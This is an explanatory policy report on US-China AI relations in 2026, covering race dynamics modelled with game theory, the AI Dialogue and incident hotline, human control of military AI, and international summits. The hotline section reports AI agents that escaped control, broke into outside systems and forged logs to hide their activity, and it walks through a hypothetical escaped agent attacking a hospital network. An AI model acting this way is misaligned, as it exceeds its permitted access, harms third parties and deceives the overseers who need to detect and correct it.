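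The copying may already be declining. Anthropic now hides its models' full reasoning, and says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data available to copiers by 90 to 99 per cent. If the reduction lasts, the American lead should grow, but Chinese developers would have less to lose from an American delay. ChinaTalk doubts it will last, especially in programming, where a copier can still see each action a model takes and test whether the code works.

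All these calculations give every month of lead the same value. If AI begins to improve itself very quickly, the final few months could matter more than all the earlier ones. The leading developer would then be least willing to wait when waiting would be most useful.

Washington also hasn't said how much of a lead it needs. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people there how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If the United States leads by L months and insists on keeping a lead of R months, it can give up only L − R months by slowing down. If R rises whenever L does, it can never give up any.

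Qian thinks Americans exaggerate several Chinese advantages. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into frontier models. And of 100 leading Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. These figures make a sudden Chinese leap during a 90-day wait unlikely, though they don't rule out China catching up eventually.

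A very large lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites FP Analytics, which warned in 2025 that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

### When does racing pay?

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why two countries might race even if both would be safer going slowly. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China. The numbers only rank the outcomes, from best (4) to worst (0).

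In a prisoner's dilemma, each country most wants to race while the other holds back:

| Prisoner's dilemma | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Promising to hold back does not help, because each country would gain by breaking its promise.

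An assurance game swaps the two best outcomes:

| Assurance game | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains itself | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| US races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each country now prefers joint restraint even to winning alone, but it still does worst if it holds back and the other does not. Suppose the United States thinks China will hold back with probability p. For the United States, holding back is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, that is, when p is at least two-thirds.

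As the Center for American Progress argues, the two countries can hold talks about pacing without first trusting each other. But to hold back, each would need to be fairly confident that the other would too, whether through inspections or some other means. A country with a lead would need less confidence. If holding back alone were worth 1 to the United States instead of 0, because it could lose some ground and still be ahead, it would need only a one-half probability that China would also hold back.

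### Which beliefs change the game

A country would prefer joint restraint to winning alone only if it thinks a reckless victory could be worse than no victory. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how much worse it has to be in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Two of them belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

In the model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause for safety. A state that races is more likely to get there first, but if it does, there is a 15 per cent chance that nobody can control the result. A state that pauses can still win later, and safely. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 minus W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1. Loss of control gives both states a payoff of minus C. If C is 2, losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is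 good.

Take two evenly matched states, a winner that takes everything, and little doubt that somebody can build superintelligence. The formulas then give three ranges:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game, and each will pause if it expects the other to.
- If C is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

Different beliefs change these limits. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize, the limits fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If the states are twice as unsure about the technology, the limits fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Trump says that whoever wins AI wins, which in effect sets W at its maximum, and he calls the fear of AI a hoax, which sets C close to zero. Racing is the rational choice for a president with those beliefs. The Party journal Qiushi implied a much higher C when it warned in November that AI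 could threaten human survival, but an assurance game requires both governments to hold such beliefs.

The results change again if one state has a lead. Suppose it would win nine times in ten if both states made the same choice. When C is between about 1.0 and 3.7, the leader pauses and the follower races. The New Indian Express says Amodei's essay describes this situation, and argues that it ends when the follower becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when its chips run short. The formulas support that argument. An evenly matched state joins a pause once C reaches 1.6, but the follower joins only at 3.7, because it would probably lose even if both states paused and so has less to lose by racing. In this model, using chip controls to widen the lead makes China less willing to hold back.

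Supporters of the controls can use the same formulas to argue that a big lead can make the world safer, even though it makes an agreement harder. The chance of catastrophe is about 5 per cent if the leader pauses and the follower races, compared with 15 per cent if both race, because the leader still wins two times in three when it pauses. This argument is close to Amodei's position, and it holds only if the leader does pause.

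Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that a government can consistently believe that superintelligence offers a huge prize and poses little risk. They argue that it would give its owner a decisive advantage only if it improved extremely fast, which is also when its developers would be most likely to lose control of it. This is a serious problem for people who justify racing by the size of the prize. A government could reply that it expects slower progress and a smaller advantage, but then coming second would also be less disastrous.

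The model treats each country as a single person who makes one choice, and it assumes that both fear catastrophe equally. Its 15 per cent is a rough figure drawn from surveys of researchers. The numbers illustrate how beliefs affect the choice, but they are not a sound basis for predicting what Trump or Xi will do.

### Is China racing for superintelligence?

Some Chinese companies say they want to build superintelligence. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, announced a roadmap towards it with more than $53 billion of investment (Roussel et al.). DeepSeek's founder reportedly wanted far more chips than he could get.

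The Chinese government's behaviour shows less sign of such a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and says that China is not obviously acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. The paper quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says that people associated with the United States have constructed the story of such a race almost entirely by themselves. His claim goes too far, given Wu's announcement, and public statements would not reveal a secret programme.

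But a secret programme would still need chips, and Chinese officials turned away most of the H200s that Washington offered. A government racing to build superintelligence would surely have let them in. Turning them away makes more sense if China wants its own chip industry and, as its AI Plus plan says, AI in every part of the economy. Chinese AI companies are also short of money. The six leading ones together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

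A few Chinese companies are probably aiming for superintelligence, while the state mainly wants wide use of AI and self-reliance. Rendall and colleagues argue that Washington is not racing consistently either, since it allows H200 chips to be sold to China. They also warn that China could start racing if it became convinced that the United States was doing so. American officials who describe a race to the death could therefore help cause one.

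If China is not racing to build superintelligence, it would give up little today by promising not to build it. Agreeing to a general limit on the pace of AI development would be a much larger sacrifice, because China would have to stop catching up in the ordinary uses of AI it cares about most.

### The race among American companies

American executives often say that they cannot slow down because of China. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) argues that they face the strongest pressure from one another. The timing of new models supports this, since OpenAI matched Mythos's success against a simulated network before any Chinese developer is known to have done so.

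Financial incentives push the same way. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a few lightly regulated companies competing for customers and investors, and thinks that Anthropic is winning. Anthropic was preparing to go public and reportedly told investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. A slowdown could help it keep its lead, so Karpf does not want the industry to police itself. Altman and Musk supported the call even though their companies compete with Anthropic, so it is less likely to be a simple grab for advantage. The big companies could still all welcome rules that smaller ones could not afford to follow.

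American companies have occasionally held back. After their models broke into other organisations' systems, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training new ones, then largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards, the Center for American Progress reports. But the companies' rivalry weakens the idea, which Rendall and colleagues trace to the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, that America can give up part of its lead to make AI safe. Several companies share the lead over China, and none of them can slow down without falling behind the others.

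China probably affects the pace of American AI development mainly by giving opponents of regulation their best argument. David Sacks has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". Yet in the summer of 2026 the US government kept Anthropic's newest models off the market for weeks and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6, without asking China to do the same. Those measures delayed the use of finished models but did not slow work on new ones. Congress could slow that work without China's consent by passing a law that makes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wait equally long before using a new model to build the next one.

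## What did the two governments agree between September and November 2026?

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold an AI Dialogue and to set up a direct line for warning each other of AI incidents. Neither promise is legally binding, and the negotiators left nearly all the details for a second round of talks in November. There is no known public record of that round. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, he also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but did not explain what they would be.

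### New York and Washington

Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September, the first of four days of trade consultations that ended in Washington. China's commerce ministry counts this as the first session of the AI Dialogue. Its spokesman, He Yadong, announced the session on 24 September among several trade results and did not say what the two sides had discussed, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

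Four days later, the ministry explained that Bessent and He Lifeng would run the AI Dialogue in their roles as lead trade negotiators, as Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports. It helps that the two men meet often and have their presidents' attention. But neither specializes in AI safety, and if the trade talks break down, the AI Dialogue could too.

Bessent concentrated on the incident channel in those meetings, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The negotiators discussed few specifics. People involved on the Chinese side said that time had been very short and that they planned to take up concrete questions in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster.

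Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September. He said that the two countries could continue the talks and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

### Two accounts of one agreement

Each government published its own list of the summit's results. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, and Tulsa Today reprinted it in *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day.

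| Subject | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Direct line | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | Not mentioned |
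| Military crisis communication | Not mentioned | The two militaries will conclude a memorandum "as soon as possible" |
| Nuclear arms control | Trump called for talks that include Russia | Not mentioned |

The two governments could read "by November" and "in November" differently, since an American official who acted in October would have met only the first deadline. The Chinese commerce ministry's later wording, "before the end of November", fits both. The word "exchange" is even less precise. The Korea Times took it to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, in which case no separate session on AI would be required.

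The difference between "SI" and "AI" is harmless for now, because US law defines both terms the same way. But if the United States later adopted a narrower definition of SI, China would count some events as AI incidents that the United States would not count as SI incidents.

Neither government mentioned chip controls, distillation, open-weight models or pacing. Beijing never confirmed Bessent's protocol to keep powerful models away from criminals, and neither list includes it. The phrase "risks and benefits" lets Beijing raise AI development as well as governance.

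### What November added

Bessent described a more ambitious agenda on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, not just views. He also wanted the AI Dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. These were one American official's expectations, though. He also told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences.

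Xi was much more general when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November. He said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). CNA, citing the Chinese account, reports that the presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The White House had not yet published its own account.

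The next day Trump told reporters in Washington that super intelligence "may be too super", and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody announced what the guardrails would contain, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply in each country.

Trump may have been thinking of the presidents' understanding that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI, which Bessent described on CNBC that same day. But Trump spoke of the guardrails as still to come. His tone had changed since two months earlier, when he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", but a passing promise at a press conference is weak evidence of a change in policy.

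### Did the November round take place?

Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both governments had confirmed the next round of talks for 27 November. It also reported that officials had been working out the agenda and participant list, partly online and partly in person. The Chinese business outlet Caixin still gave only the month in an article published on 24 November.

As of early December, there is no known public record that the round took place, and so no known attendees or result. It may have been held without an announcement. The Chinese commerce ministry took six days to announce the first meeting of the Board of Trade, held by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But the ministry announced the September session on AI almost at once, and both governments would have had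 good reason to publicise a second.

They could also count the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange. Bessent attended, and he had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the AI Dialogue. That would technically keep the September promise, but it would leave open the practical questions the negotiators had put off, unless officials settled them in private.

### How the incident channel is supposed to work

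Bessent describes the channel as a direct way for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents. A government that receives a warning could protect its own systems, and would be less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Companies run most frontier models, so officials may have nothing to report until a company tells them about an incident. This makes the channel different from the Cold War "red telephone" that Berkowitz says some people have likened it to, because a government knows when it has launched a missile.

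Berkowitz wrote after the summit that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each government would tell the other. The published texts leave at least four questions open:

- What is an incident? Neither government defined the word, and Bessent's condition that an incident be "serious" appears in neither text. An escaped agent would presumably qualify. A faked video of a political leader might too, since Chinese regulators treat such fakes as a major danger.
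- Who reports? Neither list names an office. In Washington the Treasury, CAISI and the National Security Agency would all have some claim to the job, and Beijing has at least as many candidates.
- How fast? There is no deadline, although the AI-assisted theft that Mandiant investigated took less than six hours.
- Does a company's accident count? The wording is broad enough to include one, but nothing in it obliges a company to tell its government.

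The Chinese side seems aware of these gaps. 玉渊谭天 listed much the same questions for November, starting with what makes a risk "major" and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a severe loss of control. It also asked what should happen when a government fails to report, which may be the hardest question. It argued convincingly that a reporting system is needed to build up a record of cases, from which people can learn how the risks develop.

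World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向* reported that the US government had published no agenda of its own by early October. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that the federal government might move slowly and that California could go first, building trust and a framework that others could later adopt. California has a law on AI incidents to build on, but it could not answer a hotline on behalf of the United States.

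### An escaped agent, step by step

Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased AI agent, and the agent escapes and starts breaking into the servers of a hospital group in Shanghai. Five things have to happen for the channel to help.

1. The company notices. This could take days, because an agent may hide what it is doing, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did by forging logs. The two governments did not agree to make developers monitor their agents.
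2. The company tells Washington. The disclosure rules in California and New York cover a loss of control that kills or injures somebody. A break-in that only slowed down a hospital's booking system would probably not count.
3. American officials decide that this is an "SI incident". It ought to be one, since the agent attacked a foreign country without human direction. But officials could also treat it as an ordinary computer crime, or wait until the company has finished investigating.
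4. Somebody in Washington contacts somebody in Beijing and chooses what to say. The hospital's engineers would most want to know which internet addresses the agent is using, which software flaws it exploits and how to shut it out. The same details would tell Beijing a good deal about an unreleased American model, and about flaws in software that Americans probably use as well.
5. Chinese officials decide whether to believe the warning. They have no agreed way to check it, and a government that had launched a deliberate attack would also want to call it an accident.

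American officials could stay silent throughout without violating the published texts. If they gave a prompt, detailed warning, the hospital could block the agent sooner, and Chinese officials would have a reason to doubt that the United States had attacked them.

If the agent came from a Chinese laboratory and attacked a bank in New York, Beijing would have to admit the accident to a government that restricts China's access to chips and already calls Chinese models dangerous. Beijing would be tempted to say nothing until American investigators had traced the attack.

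An escape is harder to classify if it does not affect the other country. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without authorisation, ChinaTechNews reports. If no Chinese system was affected, an American official might see no reason to call Beijing. But 玉渊谭天 says both governments need to know at once about any escaped model so that they can judge how dangerous it is. The published texts contain no provision for informing Australia.

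### How much to expect from it

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, held a discussion in October about how to run the talks, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Brookings favours keeping the exchange modest and technical. That is sensible because the delegates in Geneva spent much of their time on chip controls. The two governments can agree on a form for reporting incidents without first agreeing on who should lead the world in AI.

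The Asia Society is more worried about the agencies at each end of the channel. It argues that if they cannot handle a warning, the two countries will have a channel but no process. The hospital example supports this, because the warning could fail twice before anyone in Washington had a reason to contact Beijing.

Each country could fix much of the problem on its own. Congress could require American developers to report escapes promptly, whatever China does. China could extend its supervision to models that companies are still testing internally, which its 2023 rules on generative AI don't cover. Modest talks between the two governments would be more useful if both had taken these steps first, because each would then have information to share.

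Sceptics doubt that Beijing would use the line at all, and they have a strong case, because it has suspended contacts during disputes over Taiwan. Their doubt seems most justified for warnings that Beijing would have to send. Beijing will probably be more willing to receive them, since American models have been behind the worst known escapes and Chinese officials worry about what American laboratories are building. Washington may also be more willing to receive warnings than to send them, as it would be reluctant to describe an unreleased model to its main rival.

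Even a channel that both governments used faithfully would help only after something had gone wrong. Gilad Abiri wrote in the Caixin article that the next subject worth discussing is what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods is a step in that direction, but it does not require anyone to run the tests. Trump has opposed binding rules of that kind at home, so American negotiators are unlikely to offer them to China.

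### What is binding?

Nothing the two governments have published about AI since September looks legally binding. The two September lists impose no duties on companies, set no penalties, and include no procedure for settling disputes about what they mean.

The November exchange and the incident channel still carry some political weight because both governments put them in writing as results of a presidential summit. Each can embarrass the other by quoting what the other published. The channel is the firmer commitment to build something, but it has no deadline. On 10 November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

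The other promises are weaker. The exchange of testing methods comes from Bessent's speech, and the joint guardrails come from Trump's remarks to reporters. The understanding on military decisions comes from Bessent's interview and appears in no written statement from the Shenzhen talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. These promises could become firmer, but either president could abandon them without breaking a written agreement.

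### The strains before Miami

Relations worsened soon after Shenzhen. In late November the Trump administration announced new 20 per cent tariffs on Chinese goods. The tariffs were in line with its earlier understanding with Beijing, but the administration warned that it could double the rate if trade talks collapsed, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. On 30 November China introduced export controls on robots, and the United States issued its warning about doing business in China. China's commerce ministry complained that the US telecommunications regulator had introduced more than 20 measures against China since the Busan summit of October 2025.

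Sky News Arabia, citing the Financial Times, reports that the United States also accuses China of breaking its promise to ease supplies of rare earths to American companies, and that China has extended its suspension of some export restrictions only until January, when the trade truce ends.

The trade dispute could affect the AI Dialogue because Bessent and He Lifeng are responsible for both sets of talks. They could keep the AI talks going to show that the relationship still works, or postpone them while trying to save the truce. Trump may also have less to offer. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that Trump had less room to deliver on promises since the midterm elections. But an incident line should be easier to protect than a tariff deal because it costs little and takes nothing from American farmers or manufacturers.

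Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The tariff cuts and the future of the truce will probably come first, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that both governments may start with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust. They should also find it easy to name the two offices that will answer the incident line.

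## What have they agreed about AI in weapons and nuclear command?

In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the promise. Two years later, according to Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should also take part in other military decisions, but no written statement from their talks includes this. Outsiders cannot check whether either government keeps these promises. That matters more for drones than for nuclear weapons, because an army may gain an advantage by letting drones act alone, while both governments already want tight control over nuclear weapons.

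### The Lima statement

After Biden met Xi in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, the White House (2024) announced that the two leaders had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary included the same point. The presidents also wanted militaries to develop AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", but this wording does not prohibit anything specific.

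The nuclear promise covers only the decision to use the weapons, which comes at the end of a long chain. Satellites and radars detect launches, computers combine the data, officers judge whether an attack is real, and planners suggest targets for a counterattack. AI could do much of this work without breaking the promise. If an AI system reported that missiles were almost certainly on their way and recommended a response, the president would still decide, but within minutes and with little information from any other source.

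In December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution demanding human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, including any AI in it. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against it, but China did not. The resolution also referred to the future total elimination of nuclear weapons, which may have put off countries that own them, so the American vote doesn't prove that Washington wants to automate nuclear command. Still, Washington turned down a chance to extend the Lima principle to the systems that inform a president's decision.

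Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in those systems unrealistic. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, he would rather the two governments agree on red lines and detailed risk assessments, and bring in Britain, France and Russia. That seems sensible, because a total ban would also forbid harmless uses, such as software that spots a failing radar.

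The United States and China could agree on the Lima statement largely because it required them to give up so little. Jake Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons (White House, 2024). He worried more that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" about either technology, and said they had to start somewhere.

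China appears to have changed its position. A few months earlier, it had refused to join a text from a meeting in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches. When a reporter raised this, Sullivan would say only that the two countries now had an agreement they had not had at Woodside. Beijing may have objected less to the principle than to signing a document that other countries had written. Sullivan also admitted that he had no assurance that Trump would carry the agreement forward.

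### What Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed

Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding on CNBC on 20 November 2026, the day after the two presidents met. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview he said only that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

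These are very different promises. If humans must be involved in any military decision, a person has to take part even when one drone attacks one truck. If the rule covers only the launch of a major operation, a general could order an offensive and then let machines choose every target.

The Chinese account is more general than either. Xi asked only that AI "always remains under human control", according to People's Daily's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The article does not connect AI with weapons or armed forces. Xi has used similar language about all kinds of AI since 2023, so a Chinese official could sincerely confirm that the presidents had agreed on human control without meaning what Bessent meant.

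One other piece of evidence supports the military understanding. American delegates at a UN weapons conference in Geneva that week said Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays a Guardian report. So the subject probably did come up in Shenzhen. But both accounts are American, and the two presidents could have discussed the subject without agreeing on it. Bessent runs the Treasury, whereas the Pentagon would have to carry out whatever Trump promised.

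### What "human involvement" can mean

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets using data from its sensors, without a person choosing them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). The International Committee of the Red Cross warns in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that the person who launches it probably won't know exactly whom or what it will strike. Several degrees of human control lie between such a weapon and a rifle, and Bessent's two versions treat them differently.

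| Who does what | Humans involved in "any military decisions"? | Human involved in launching a major operation? |
|---|---|---|
| The machine suggests targets and a person approves each strike | Yes | Yes |
| The machine selects and attacks, while a person watches and can stop it | Arguable | Yes, if a person ordered the operation |
| A person launches the machine, which then selects and attacks with nobody able to stop it | Not in the choice of targets | Yes, if a person ordered the operation |

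An army could therefore use fully autonomous weapons throughout a war and still keep the weaker promise.

Approving each strike can also become a formality. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that American forces used an AI system called Maven to help identify targets during the air strikes on Iran between February and April 2026. They hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day, according to Antena 3. Working for 24 hours without a break, one officer would have about 86 seconds to review each of 1,000 targets, and ten officers sharing the work would have about 14 minutes for each. Planners had probably chosen many of the targets well in advance, so the reviews may have taken much longer. But a mobile missile launcher can drive away within minutes, leaving little time for review.

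An officer might see such a launcher on a screen, with a recommendation to strike. The system has usually been right, and there is no time to study the images behind its conclusion. If the officer refuses and the launcher fires, people may die, and a superior will ask why the officer overruled the machine. An officer who approves a strike on what turns out to be a lorry can blame the software. This makes it easier to approve, even for someone conscientious. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to trust automated advice too readily.

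Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machines in this way unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make. Liao also thinks nobody has worked out enough concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war, which makes it hard to know which decisions to reserve for humans.

Diplomats in Geneva have asked for "context appropriate human judgment and control" in draft rules, Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March. This is more demanding than "involved", because an officer who approves every recommendation unread is involved but exercises no judgment. But "context appropriate" weakens the requirement, since each army would probably decide for itself how much judgment a particular battle allowed.

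### Two militaries that want to move faster

On 30 September 2026, five days after Trump's summit with Xi in Washington ended, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. A four-star officer will lead it, and its job will be to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. The United States last created a command in 2019, for space, according to *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (The Korea Times, 2026). Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each branch of the armed forces will also set up its own part of the command.

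Hegseth mainly argued that war was changing faster than the Pentagon could buy equipment for it. He pointed to Ukraine, where cheap drones cause an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties. Project Agincourt, an interim effort, will bring soldiers, engineers and companies together for a year to develop systems quickly. The Pentagon will test them in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

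None of this breaks the understanding that Bessent described seven weeks later. People still steer many military drones, and "autonomous" can refer to navigation as well as to choosing targets. But large numbers of cheap drones are most useful when one person can manage many of them, and that person cannot study every target.

China's military has similar ambitions. Liao, an American analyst, says the People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an enemy does. Liao's summary does not establish how much authority Chinese commanders would give AI. But if each military is trying to decide faster than the other, both will be tempted to shorten the human review that their presidents reportedly promised to protect.

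### How they have voted

At the United Nations, China has recently been more supportive of rules on military AI than the United States has. A few years ago, the United States was the more supportive of the two.

| Occasion | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| UN committee vote on autonomous weapons, November 2023 | Neither opposed nor abstained | Abstained |
| General Assembly vote on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | Against | Not against |
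| General Assembly vote on AI in the military domain, December 2025 | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| Declaration on responsible military AI | Declined to join | Declined to join |
| Geneva conference on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Reluctant to accept a binding treaty | Supported a new protocol or was open to one |

The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* records that the 2023 resolution asked only for a report and passed its committee by 164 votes to 5. According to Human Rights Watch, the United States was prominent among the few countries that kept a mandate for treaty negotiations out of a second resolution the next year. The 2025 resolution on AI in the military domain set up an informal exchange of views, held in Geneva in June 2026, which the United States did not attend.

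The November conference overlapped with the Shenzhen summit. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that campaigners count 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement on autonomous weapons and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia. But the conference works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Russia led the opposition, and early on 21 November delegates settled for two more years of talks, with no commitment to binding rules. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that activists blamed the United States as well as Russia. Diplomats involved said the Americans had looked for a compromise while the Russians obstructed.

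China risked little by being open to a treaty, since Russia was certain to object. Like the United States, China also declined to join the declaration on responsible military AI, though joining would have been an easier way to show good faith.

Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* suggests that Washington fears international rules would slow its deployment of military AI and erode its lead, and that it does not want to write standards with China at the United Nations. An unwritten understanding between the two presidents avoids both problems, which may be why Trump could accept a principle in Shenzhen that his diplomats would not put into a treaty in Geneva.

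### Is a promise worth anything if nobody can check it?

An inspector can't tell from the outside of a nuclear missile whether a president or a computer can order its launch. To find out, the inspector would have to examine some of the most secret software in the world, and its owner could change it after the inspector left.

Drones provide slightly more evidence of whether they operate without human control. If a drone finds and hits a moving target while jamming has cut its radio link, it was probably acting alone. Engineers can also examine drones that crash. But most of this evidence would appear only after fighting had begun. A military could also keep records of who approved each strike, though whether rivals could ever share and trust such records is a problem for technical verification.

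The Lima promise has some value even without inspection. Inspection is unnecessary if each country would rather keep the promise even when the other cheats, and leaders have strong reasons not to let software start a nuclear war. The main exception is a government so afraid of a surprise attack on its leaders that it considers automatic retaliation. Officials who oppose automatic retaliation can cite the public promise by both presidents.

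The Shenzhen understanding is harder to keep. A drone that needs human approval can't attack once an enemy jams its link, but one that can attack alone may still succeed. Each army therefore has a reason to stop requiring human approval whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. An unverifiable norm could still influence which weapons a military orders and how it trains its officers, and it gives negotiators a starting point. Sullivan defended the Lima statement similarly, as a foundation for later work.

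An easy promise could replace a better one. American delegates in Geneva could cite the Shenzhen promise as evidence that their government cared about human control while they resisted binding rules.

A vague promise could make an accident worse. If both governments say that a human takes part in every military decision, and a software fault then causes an American drone to fire on a Chinese ship, Beijing has more reason to think that somebody ordered the attack. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has warned about this kind of misreading. The two militaries still have to conclude the memorandum on crisis communication that China announced in September, and they could use it to define "involved" and to agree on how to report a weapon that has fired by mistake.

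## Which international bodies have handled the disagreement?

Governments have discussed AI safety at four world summits and at the United Nations, but no international body has settled any part of the dispute between the United States and China. Both countries sign general statements fairly readily, but they do more practical work in separate organizations. China does not belong to the network of government testing institutes, and the United States does not belong to China's new World AI Cooperation Organization. American and Chinese scientists have agreed on much more than their governments have, though it is hard to tell whether their agreements have influenced official texts.

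### Four summits

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 so that governments could agree on the dangers of frontier models. The United States and China both signed its declaration, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but made no binding commitments to prevent it.

The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, came a week after the official talks in Geneva. Ministers from the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a statement on managing severe risks. China attended but did not sign. The Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, did join 15 other developers in promising to publish safety frameworks and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep within limits. The promise was voluntary, and Z.ai published no hacking tests of its own for its 2026 model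 GLM-5.2.

The two countries reversed their earlier positions in Paris in February 2025. China was one of 61 signatories of a declaration on safe, ethical, open and inclusive AI, and the United States refused to sign, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The White House's Michael Kratsios recalled in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that Vice-President J. D. Vance had gone to Paris to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity".

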